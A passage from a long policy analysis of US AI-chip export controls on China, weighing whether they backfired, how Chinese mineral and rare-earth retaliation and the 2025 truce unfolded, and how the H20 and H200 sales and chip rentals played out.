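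Until 2025 Huawei was drawing on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory that it had obtained before Washington or TSMC closed the gaps in the controls, so its output in those years is weak evidence of what China can make under controls that work. Output in 2027, once the stocks have gone, will be a much better test.

### Illustration: a faster industry with less computing power

The controls can make China's chip industry grow faster and still leave the country with less computing power for many years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without controls China adds 100 units of computing power in the first year, 10 from its own chips and 90 from imports, and that both grow by 30% a year. Controls cut imports to 20 units and hold them there. Domestic output falls to 8 units because factories lose foreign tools and advice, but frightened customers and officials then make it grow by 60% a year.

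| Years after the controls | Chinese chips, no controls | Chinese chips, with controls | All chips, no controls | All chips, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 100 | 28 |
| 2 | 17 | 20 | 169 | 40 |
| 5 | 37 | 84 | 371 | 104 |
| 10 | 138 | 880 | 1,379 | 900 |
| 13 | 303 | 3,603 | 3,029 | 3,623 |

By the second year the domestic industry is larger than it would have been without controls, but China's total computing power does not reach its no-controls level until the thirteenth year. Someone who looked only at Chinese factories would say that the policy had backfired. If the controls raise domestic growth only to 40%, the industry still exceeds its no-controls size after about three years, while total computing power takes about 34 years to recover.

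Whether such a delay is worth facing a stronger rival later depends on when computing power matters most. Someone who expects AI to transform military power within five years would accept the tradeoff in the table, but someone who expects a contest lasting decades might not. Real growth would slow as the easier steps ran out, so the table shows only that the two effects can occur together, not how large either is.

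### Did the policy backfire?

Shivakumar and his co-authors at CSIS, like Nordin, think the risk of a cutoff gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to buy the domestic chips they had long resisted. Beijing's own planners, they argue, could not provide that incentive. Huawei seemed finished in 2019, yet by 2024 its Pura 70 phones had 33 Chinese components and only five foreign ones. The three concede that the controls have held back China's production of chips more advanced than 7 nanometers, but suspect that the US advantage will be short.

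The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, replies in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that China's chip drive predates the controls. It cites the 2014 fund, Made in China 2025 and the five-year plans, and argues that the controls make those plans harder to carry out by withholding lithography tools, memory and design software. The chronology is right, and Shivakumar and his co-authors themselves call the drive "long-standing". But this does not refute the backfire argument, because a drive that began in 2014 can still speed up in 2019 or 2022.

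Allen, who works at the same think tank as Shivakumar, accepts that the controls made Chinese officials and companies want their own tools more, but he denies that this is enough to produce them faster. Until October 2022, American firms could generally sell Chinese toolmakers critical parts and expert advice, and the new rules took much of that help away. Allen collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that it grew very rapidly from 2015 onward, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the 2022 controls had caused the boom, growth should have sped up.

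That evidence counts against the idea that the controls simply backfired, but it has a large gap because Huawei's toolmaking businesses do not publish accounts. Huawei had more reason than anyone to spend heavily after Washington cut it off. Allen's figures also stop before the domestic share of equipment jumped in 2024 and 2025.

Allen also argues that China came to dominate solar cells and became a leader in electric cars without any American export controls to provoke it. He cites a Bernstein Research analysis, which found that China's progress in each part of the chip industry depended mainly on how hard the technology and the market were. This is a good reason to doubt that selling China everything would have kept it dependent. But Chinese toolmakers did not have the ready supply of buyers that solar panels and cars had at each stage of improvement. A chip factory can lose months of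 production if it installs an unreliable machine, so it will rarely risk a Chinese one while it can buy a better one from abroad.

The backfire camp has the stronger case on customer behavior. Its case is weaker when it plays down the short-term advantage, because China's leading AI chipmaker produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, so China has not overcome the controls. Neither camp has evidence that Beijing became discouraged and cut its spending, which the more ambitious version of deterrence would require.

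### What happened to the companies

Several economists have compared Chinese companies affected by American rules with similar companies that were not. The best comparison comes from a 2007 rule that restricted goods with possible military uses. Officials drafted a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55%. Relative to the second group, its research spending rose by 49% and its patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the related technologies.

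This supports the backfire argument, with some reservations. Officials chose which 18 products to drop partly by considering whether China could get them elsewhere, so importers of the remaining products may have had more need to invent substitutes from the start. A firm can also patent an invention without being able to build a working lithography machine. And the 2007 rule left Chinese firms free to buy much of the foreign equipment and expertise that the 2022 rules cut off.

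Companies on the Entity List fared worse. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), economists at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, compared listed firms with similar firms that were unlisted at the time. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on a measure of solvency, so the typical firm shrank without becoming insolvent. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms had enough data to study, and none of those had been added after 2022. The economists also could not see whether firms had moved business to new, unlisted companies. If many did, the true losses are smaller.

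In *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), World Bank economists Cao, de Nicola and colleagues compared sanctioned Chinese companies with unsanctioned ones in the same industry that had similar patent records. They found that sanctions cut patent applications by 9.9%, or 14% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. But Chinese firms in the fields that supplied technology to the sanctioned companies patented slightly more. Liu and colleagues had found a much larger increase among suppliers after 2007, so the two studies agree that suppliers gain. An American cutoff hurts companies that lose their inputs but creates an opening for Chinese companies that could make them.

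*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing raised Chinese manufacturers' research intensity by 16.58% in the following year. This does not necessarily contradict the World Bank's result, because research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, which can rise even when research spending falls. For example, if a firm's sales fall by 58%, from 100 to 42, and it halves its research budget from 10 to 5, its research intensity rises from 10% to 11.9%, an increase of 19%.

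### What a fair comparison would need

Studies of listed companies cannot measure the effect of the controls on China as a whole, because the 2022 rules applied to the entire country. A better study would track Chinese suppliers' share of many types of chipmaking tool from about 2010, comparing restricted types with unrestricted ones that were equally hard to make and equally favored by Beijing before the controls. If their share of the restricted types rose above its earlier trend after each American rule, and their share of the others did not, the controls would be the likely cause. Researchers would also have to test for changes in trend in 2018 and 2019, not only in 2022, or they would mistake the response to US action against ZTE and Huawei for an older trend.

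Even this comparison could understate or overstate the effect of the controls. YMTC replaced American technology before any significant controls applied to it. If many firms did the same, fear of the controls also changed the market for unrestricted tools, and the comparison would understate the effect. It would overstate the effect if Beijing only moved subsidies from unrestricted tools to restricted ones, since the industry as a whole would have gained nothing.

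The timing of the controls also makes their effect hard to measure. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than eight weeks after the first broad controls, and demand for AI chips then soared everywhere. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would have wanted many more AI chips, and Chinese investors would have financed more chipmakers. A study that compares China before and after October 2022 will therefore attribute some effects of the AI boom to the controls. Separating the two requires comparing China with countries that had the boom but not the controls, and no other country has both China's industrial policy and a market of its size.

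## Did Chinese retaliation escalate the dispute or settle it?

Chinese retaliation first widened the dispute and then helped pause it. From 2023 to October 2025, Beijing responded to American pressure with increasingly broad measures. Three weeks after the broadest of them, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce that suspended both sides' newest restrictions. The truce was still in force in late 2026, but the two governments had renewed it for only two months, and Washington had just tightened its chip rules again.

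Governments publish their restrictions, so retaliation is easier to date than the growth of an industry. The purpose of each restriction is less clear because China described most of its measures as ordinary security rules. Analysts therefore have to infer the link to an American move from the timing and the target.

| Chinese measure | Move that came before it | Gap | Scope compared with that move |
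|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Micron, March 31, 2023; purchase ban, May 21 | US chip rules, October 7, 2022 | 175 days to the review, 226 to the ban | Much narrower |
| Licenses for gallium and germanium, announced July 3, 2023 | Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, June 30, 2023 | 3 days | Narrower, but for buyers in every country |
| Ban on selling several minerals to the US, December 3, 2024 | US rules on chipmaking tools and memory, December 2, 2024 | 1 day | Roughly similar |
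| Licenses for seven rare earths, April 4, 2025 | US tariffs, April 2, 2025 | 2 days | Wider, and different in kind |
| Worldwide rare-earth rules, October 9, 2025 | US affiliates rule, September 29, 2025 | 10 days | Much wider |

The Dutch limits belong in the table because the Netherlands adopted them after American lobbying.

### Replies to the chip rules

Micron, an American memory chip maker, was the first target. China's internet regulator gave little explanation when it announced a security review of Micron's products, as DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China's Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) noted. Seven weeks later the regulator cited "a major security risk" and told operators of "critical information infrastructure", which includes banks and telephone networks, to stop buying from Micron. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis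 in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023).

Closing part of the Chinese market to Micron was mild compared with the US rules of October 2022, which denied China a whole class of technology. Micron earned about 11% of its revenue in China, according to TechNode's *China bars US chipmaker Micron from key infrastructure projects* (2023). It stood to lose less than that because it could still sell to ordinary Chinese customers. The affected buyers could get similar memory from South Korea, so the restriction did China little harm.

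Gallium and germanium gave Beijing a stronger means of retaliation. Manufacturers use these metals in radar, fast electronics and infrared sensors, and China produces most of the world's supply. From August 2023, Chinese exporters needed a license to sell them abroad. Trivium China's *Beijing bans critical mineral exports to US* (2024) treats this as the first in a series of controls that later included graphite. Beijing announced the graphite controls in October 2023, three days after Washington adopted its stricter test for chips. A license requirement is flexible because officials can approve every shipment, delay a few or refuse them all without publishing another rule.

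In December 2024 China imposed export controls aimed specifically at the United States. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) prohibited exports of dual-use goods to American military users. It also barred in principle the sale of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to any American buyer, and added stricter checks on graphite. The ministry cited national security and nonproliferation and did not mention the chip rules that Washington had announced the day before. Still, few people thought the timing was a coincidence. Beijing must have prepared the notice in advance, since a ministry is unlikely to draft and clear such a measure overnight.

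Antimony, used in ammunition and flame retardants, shows what the minerals controls could do. The United States mined none and had little in reserve. China began licensing antimony exports in September 2024, and within about three months its shipments fell 97% and prices rose 200%, according to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*. Because this happened before the December ban, CSIS thought the ban might make little further difference to the antimony market.

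If antimony accounts for 1% of a product's cost, tripling its price raises the product's cost by only about 2%. Running out of an ingredient does much more harm, because the factory cannot finish the product at any price. China's controls on rare earths caused shortages of this kind in 2025.

### The reply to tariffs that hurt most

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines nearly all of the heavier ones. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep magnets working at high temperatures, so makers of car motors, jet engines and missiles depend on these metals. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, their alloys and compounds, and some magnets that contain them. The law firm Pillsbury lists the seven as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium.

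The immediate cause was tariffs rather than chip controls. Trump had announced an extra 34% tariff on Chinese goods two days before Beijing announced the licenses and a 34% tariff of its own. Washington did not restrict Nvidia's H20 until later that month. The Chinese tariff was proportionate, since it matched the American rate. The licenses were not, because refusing one could stop trade rather than just make it more expensive, and because they covered buyers in every country. Officials took longer to process applications, and several European manufacturers suffered delays, according to CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*. Chinese customs figures for May showed magnet exports about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week that month because it was short of magnets.

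The tariff dispute then spread to the chip controls. In late May Washington stopped American firms from selling chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after negotiators in London agreed on terms for rare earths. American officials had justified their technology controls on security grounds, but they gave this one up as part of a trade settlement.

Critics of chip denial therefore should not blame it for the whole magnet shortage. China imposed the April controls, its most effective form of pressure, in a dispute over tariffs, and might have done so even if Washington had never restricted chips. But Beijing had already spent almost two years learning to license mineral exports, mostly in response to chip measures, and this experience probably made the April controls easier to impose.

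### The affiliates rule and October 2025

The autumn exchange began with what American officials saw as a gap in the Entity List. A listed company could buy restricted goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) cited such "diversion concerns" and automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. This affiliates rule combined the stakes of listed companies, so it covered a firm owned 30% by one and 20% by another.

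China's commerce ministry complained that the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) that pausing it for a year would save only 245 license applications. A supplier that expects a refusal may stop selling without applying, so the number of applications is a poor measure of how much trade the rule would have prevented.

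Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, shows how far the effects could spread. The new rule covered it because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on September 30. A few days later, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers on several continents began to worry about their supplies.

On October 9 Beijing issued its broadest controls yet. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need Chinese permission to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another. The notice covered magnets, parts containing them, and the metal targets that chipmakers use to coat wafers, if specified Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of an item's value. Beijing would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users, and would decide case by case on exports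 for making logic chips of 14 nanometers or smaller or for AI research with potential military uses. Companion notices covered equipment and technology for lithium batteries, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

Much of this imitated American practice. The notice had its own 50% ownership clause, and its 14-nanometer limit resembles the one Washington set for Chinese factories in 2022. The law firm White & Case observed in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* that China had never before used its export controls to regulate trade between foreign countries. The ownership clause was a proportionate answer to the affiliates rule. The rest went much further, since it could have stopped shipments by European, Japanese and Korean manufacturers with no ties to either government's lists.

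Beijing denied that it was retaliating. A few days later, MOFCOM explained the rules by pointing to the military uses of rare earths and to wars abroad, and called the controls a normal refinement of its own system. It raised the affiliates rule separately, when asked about Trump's reaction, as one of several restrictions Washington had introduced in the 20 days after trade talks in Madrid.

Some of the ministry's other remarks suggest that it had planned the controls before September 29. It said it had already assessed their effect on supply chains and notified other governments, which is a lot to do in ten days, eight of which were a Chinese public holiday. Beijing more likely had most of the text ready and used the affiliates rule as the occasion to publish it. If so, the American rule explains the timing of the Chinese controls better than it explains their breadth.

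Trump replied on October 10 by threatening a further 100% tariff and export controls on all critical software. In April he had likewise answered China's retaliatory 34% tariff by adding 50 percentage points to his own and then raising it again. In October China's commerce ministry accused Washington of a "double standard", saying that the American control list had more than 3,000 items and China's only about 900.

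Both governments soon tried to de-escalate. Their officials held working-level talks on October 13, according to Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*. Three days later, according to Trivium China's *MofCom claps back at Bessent and Greer* (2025), Chinese officials were promising to approve most applications but did not offer to withdraw the controls.

### What each side suspended

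Under the truce, the United States kept its chip rules of 2022 to 2024 in force but suspended the affiliates rule for a year, cut its fentanyl-related tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, and paused port measures against Chinese shipping. China suspended the October rules and its retaliatory tariffs, promised to end its investigations of American chip companies, and agreed to help restore Nexperia's exports. It also promised to buy 25 million tons of American soybeans a year through 2028.

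The White House overstated what it had won. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), expected China to issue general licenses that would amount to the "de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Chambers' *International Trade* pointed out that China had suspended six of its October notices without abolishing them, and advised companies to keep preparing for them. The rare-earth licensing requirements of April 2025 were not among the six. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that a year later rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, although China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026.

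The parts of Notice 61 that applied to goods made abroad never took effect. They were due to start on December 1, but Beijing suspended them on November 7. It had gotten the United States to suspend a security rule partly by threatening controls it had not yet used.

Retaliation continued in 2026 on a smaller scale. After the Pentagon added Chinese firms to its list of companies that support China's military, Beijing stopped dual-use exports to ten American companies in June and barred government purchases from 46. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) called the move largely symbolic. In August China answered restrictions by the American telecommunications regulator with tighter controls on drone exports, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and measures against six American organizations. This time the commerce ministry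 openly called its actions countermeasures. It described them as "overall restrained" and said it wanted to preserve stable trade relations, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). In October Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and the ministry protested, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

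The truce came under more strain in November 2026. Early in the month, Washington extended its pause of the affiliates rule to January 10, 2027 (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026). On November 9, Beijing extended its pause of the October rules to the same date (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The Chinese extensions also covered tariffs, port fees and measures against American companies on two Chinese lists (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

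A week later, on November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on remote access to American chips. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. China's Foreign Ministry denounced "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

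Washington persisted with its new chip rule, but on November 24 Beijing still extended its expiring suspension of the minerals ban. Beijing had imposed that ban in December 2024 in response to an earlier chip rule. The concession runs only to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that sales to American military users remain prohibited. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, so Beijing may simply be waiting to see what it can get there.

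### Does the dispute snowball?

*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a Rhodium Group essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that American controls and Chinese responses have a "snowball effect". To keep its technological lead, Washington adopts harsher measures to slow Chinese AI. A cornered China then looks for leverage over the United States, possibly including pressure around Taiwan. The essay adds that governments and companies are racing without a clear idea of what winning would mean, so the race, like Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, has no obvious stopping point.

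Events up to October 2025 fit the argument well. China's retaliation first targeted one company, Micron, then a handful of minerals, and then goods made all over the world. China took months to act against Micron, but its main replies after that came within ten days. Beijing did seek leverage, and it found a good deal of it.

The best reply to the spiral model is that both governments backed away at the height of the dispute, within a month of seeing how much each could hurt the other. In 2026, China answered new American measures with smaller ones. The leverage that Rhodium Group expected to escalate the conflict seems to have restrained it. Beijing would probably have wanted such leverage even without the chip controls. Matthew Pottinger cites Chinese trade pressure on Australia, Japan and Norway, none of which had started a campaign of chip denial.

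In a spiral, each side's measures must also provoke the other's. American measures clearly prompted some of the Chinese ones, or at least determined when Beijing announced them. Chinese retaliation prompted higher American tariffs in April 2025, but there is much less evidence that it caused new American chip controls. Washington justified new controls by citing military AI in December 2024, evasion through subsidiaries in September 2025 and smuggling through third countries in November 2026. Officials could have had unstated reasons, but these concerns would have existed even if Beijing had never restricted mineral exports. Possible exceptions are the design-software restriction of May 2025, which Washington soon lifted, and Trump's threat on October 10, 2025 to restrict software, which he did not carry out.

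The reply is therefore persuasive about the year after the truce, but less so about the future. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as threats to the truce. The two governments must also renew the arrangement every two months, and it could fail at any renewal.

### Was Beijing testing American resolve?

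The deterrence model offers a different explanation of the same events. China first acted against one company, saw that it suffered little for doing so, and went further. In July 2025 Washington gave up its restriction on design software after China had restricted rare earth exports. Three months later Beijing tried far broader restrictions, and Washington gave up the affiliates rule. This is roughly how a government would behave if it had learned in July that pressure works.

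Some Chinese behavior since then also fits. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters in the report AsiaOne carried that China would now fulfil its promises "step by step" rather than all at once. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said China had gained strategic space on Taiwan and an easing of the technology embargo, while the United States had gained nothing.

But the October rules followed a new American restriction rather than a new concession. Washington had adopted the affiliates rule two weeks after the Madrid talks, which looked to Beijing like bad faith. A government that expected the other side to break its word would also deliver concessions slowly. And if Beijing had concluded from the suspension of the affiliates rule that Washington would yield to pressure, it had an excellent reason to press again after the remote-access rule. It threatened to, but extended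 the minerals pause instead. The probing account explains the lead-up to October 2025 better than the year that followed.

### How far the minerals deter Washington

Mutual deterrence, in which each government holds back because the other could hurt it, explains more of the record. Each side suspended its strongest new measure instead of abolishing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its suspension so that the affiliates rule would return automatically unless officials extended the pause. China could reinstate its October rules just as easily. The two governments then chose the same new expiry date for their suspensions.

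It is harder to prove that Washington acted out of fear of a minerals cutoff. The truce also brought soybean sales and Chinese promises on fentanyl, and Trump might have wanted those enough to suspend a rule his officials had just issued. The case for deterrence rests mainly on the order of events and the damage that the much narrower April controls had already done. Whatever deterrence there was did not prevent the new chip controls of November 2026.

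An example with invented numbers shows why a threat might stop one American rule but not another. Suppose a full cutoff of Chinese rare earths would do the United States 10 units of harm. A broad rule against Chinese companies would bring Washington 4 units of benefit but carry a 60% risk of provoking the cutoff. The expected loss of 6 exceeds the benefit, so Washington holds back. A narrower rule would bring only 1 unit of benefit, but the risk of a cutoff is 5%, which makes the expected loss 0.5, so Washington goes ahead. Beijing faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether to answer the narrower rule with a drastic measure.

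The balance also depends on how quickly the United States can replace Chinese supplies. If new mines and magnet factories halve the loss from a cutoff to 5, the expected loss from the broad rule falls to 3, and Washington should adopt it even though China is just as likely to retaliate. This gives Beijing a reason to keep American alternatives from growing. In June 2026 it cut off ten companies, including MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth. The American government had invested in both.

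## What happened when Washington eased the controls and then tightened them again?

Washington has eased its chip controls twice since 2022, for Nvidia's H20 in July 2025 and for the much stronger H200 that December. Both times Beijing stopped or limited purchases by Chinese companies. In November 2026 Washington tightened the controls again, and Beijing protested but kept the truce going. These reversals are the closest thing to an experiment testing the two models, because American policy changed sharply within months while China's leaders stayed the same.

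### The H20 in 2025

The H20 is poor for training large models but good for running finished ones, so Chinese companies wanted it. The April 2025 license requirement stopped the sales. Jensen Huang then lobbied Trump in person to let them resume, according to *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a Phenomenal World essay on the administration's AI policy. Huang argued that it was better for the United States if China depended on American chips than if it had none. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, objected that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, Wccftech reported.

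After Washington eased the controls, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including ways to track the chips or shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such "backdoors". Officials told Chinese developers not to buy the H20 and to use Chinese chips or older hardware instead. A few weeks later the regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips, and in the autumn customs officers stepped up checks on chip shipments at major ports.

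Phenomenal World blames the guidance against buying on a remark by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough "that their developers get addicted" to American technology. "Addicted" was a bad choice of word in China, where people remember that Britain used gunships to force the country to accept opium.

Lutnick's remark makes the episode hard to interpret. In 2016 Xi had called dependence on foreign technology a hidden danger, and now an American official was saying that the sale was meant to make China dependent. A leader who feared a cutoff might well refuse, so the refusal does not refute the spiral model. It does count against the usual advice that goes with the model, which is to sell China some chips to calm it, because more American chips would have given China more to lose in the next cutoff. But a government that mainly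 wanted to build up its own chipmakers would also have refused, and would have found the remark a convenient excuse.

One Chinese request that summer seems to fit the deterrence model better. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Beijing had won a concession on the H20 and was asking for a larger one. But negotiators make requests whether or not the other side has just given way, and the autumn truce left the memory limits in force. The choice of memory is more revealing, because Chinese companies need foreign memory to make their own AI chips. Beijing was turning down the finished American product while asking for a part that would help Huawei replace it.

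### The terms of the H200 sales

The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20 on the Bureau of Industry and Security's measure of performance, but it belongs to an older generation than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington continued to withhold. When Trump agreed to the sales, he wrote on social media that 25% "will be paid to the United States of America", ArcaMax reported. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD had promised the government 15% of their revenue from the weaker chips they sold to China. A seller that gives up 25% of its revenue has to raise its price by a third to earn as much per chip as before.

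These payments weakened the security argument for the controls. A fee does not make it safer to sell a chip that would help China's army, and Washington had little reason to withhold chips that would not. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the controls were partly about money. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported alarm about the sales in both parties.

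The January 2026 rule added conditions beyond the performance limit and the volume cap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay orders from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment. The buyer had to screen the people who used its computers, and the application had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The bureau also kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China.

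Some of these conditions probably put Beijing off. Requirements to send each batch through an American laboratory and tell Washington who would use the chips were unlikely to reassure a regulator that suspected Nvidia of hiding tracking devices in them.

The sales also looked temporary from the start. Eight days after the bureau announced the rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict chip exports to China, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill had fifteen Republican co-sponsors besides its author, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposed it. A Chinese official following the debate could see that the sales depended heavily on Trump's support.

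### How many chips reached China

In November 2026 the committee published licensing records that usually stay confidential. Readers can use them to follow the H200 and its AMD equivalent from license application to delivery.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked Washington for permission to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Washington approved in the same period | 879,868 |
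| Beijing considered allowing, July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 |
| ByteDance and Tencent had received by mid-August 2026 | About 20,000 |

The first number comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) and the second from Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The last two cover only the H200.

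The approved chips would have added a lot to China's computing power. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so 880,000 of them would roughly equal the computing power of all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Beijing took a small fraction of the chips Washington offered.

Almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China in the first half of 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "very few" shipments and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers.

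Beijing had just begun to make exceptions. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) reports that the total under discussion was less than half of what Chinese companies had requested. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the weeks before August 19, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

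Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the power supply to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026).

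The records caused an outcry in Washington because Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies. That percentage is right for approvals but not for deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after they had their licenses.

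Chinese companies would have bought far more if they could. In October, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price (*China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026)). Nvidia warned that it might not be able to fill the orders. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so true demand may be smaller. Even so, orders this large make it unlikely that lack of interest kept the H200 numbers low.

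### Calm, new demands or independence

If easing the controls had calmed a frightened China, Beijing should have bought the chips and relaxed some of its own restrictions. It bought few chips, and it suspended its broad minerals rules in November 2025, a month before Trump allowed the H200 sales, in exchange for other American concessions. In August 2026, when the first H200s were arriving, Beijing was tightening controls on drone exports and taking other countermeasures against unrelated American restrictions.

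Under the deterrence model, Beijing should have taken the chips and demanded better ones, but it left most of them unbought. A concession can still encourage a rival that makes little use of it, if the rival believes its own pressure produced the concession. Bresnick thinks Washington softened its technology policy because China's rare-earth controls had "spooked" it. If Chinese leaders agree, they learned from the H200 decision that pressure works. One would then expect more pressure from them, yet their retaliation was milder in 2026 than in 2025.

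Beijing's behavior looks most like that of a government that had already chosen independence. It let a few leading companies have some American chips and reserved most of the market for Chinese producers. Bresnick argues that relaxing the controls does not keep China dependent, and the H20 and H200 episodes support him, because two rounds of easing did not persuade Beijing to drop its instructions to buy Chinese chips. When Washington stopped shutting Nvidia out of the Chinese market, Beijing itself kept the company out of much of it. Huang's plan to keep China dependent on American chips therefore needs Beijing's consent, which has been limited.

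Bresnick also believes that strict controls would do little to speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Episodes of easing cannot test that claim, or show when or why Beijing chose independence. A government that chose it in 2014 out of ambition would have rationed the H200. So would one that chose it in 2019 out of fear, after Washington cut off ZTE and Huawei, since renewed sales would not have restored its trust in American suppliers.

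### Rented and smuggled chips

Beijing could ration the H200 with less harm because Chinese companies had other ways to use American chips. The simplest was to rent them. A Chinese company that is barred from buying Blackwell chips can send its data to a Malaysian data center that has them, train a model there, and bring the model home, so only data crosses China's border. ByteDance and Alibaba both trained models in third countries.

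Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, filled data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips to China, but the company says it complies with all export laws.

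The American response was slow. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 American agents inspected a site in Singapore, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and the Justice Department took over the criminal case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that Commerce, which was in charge, had not added it.

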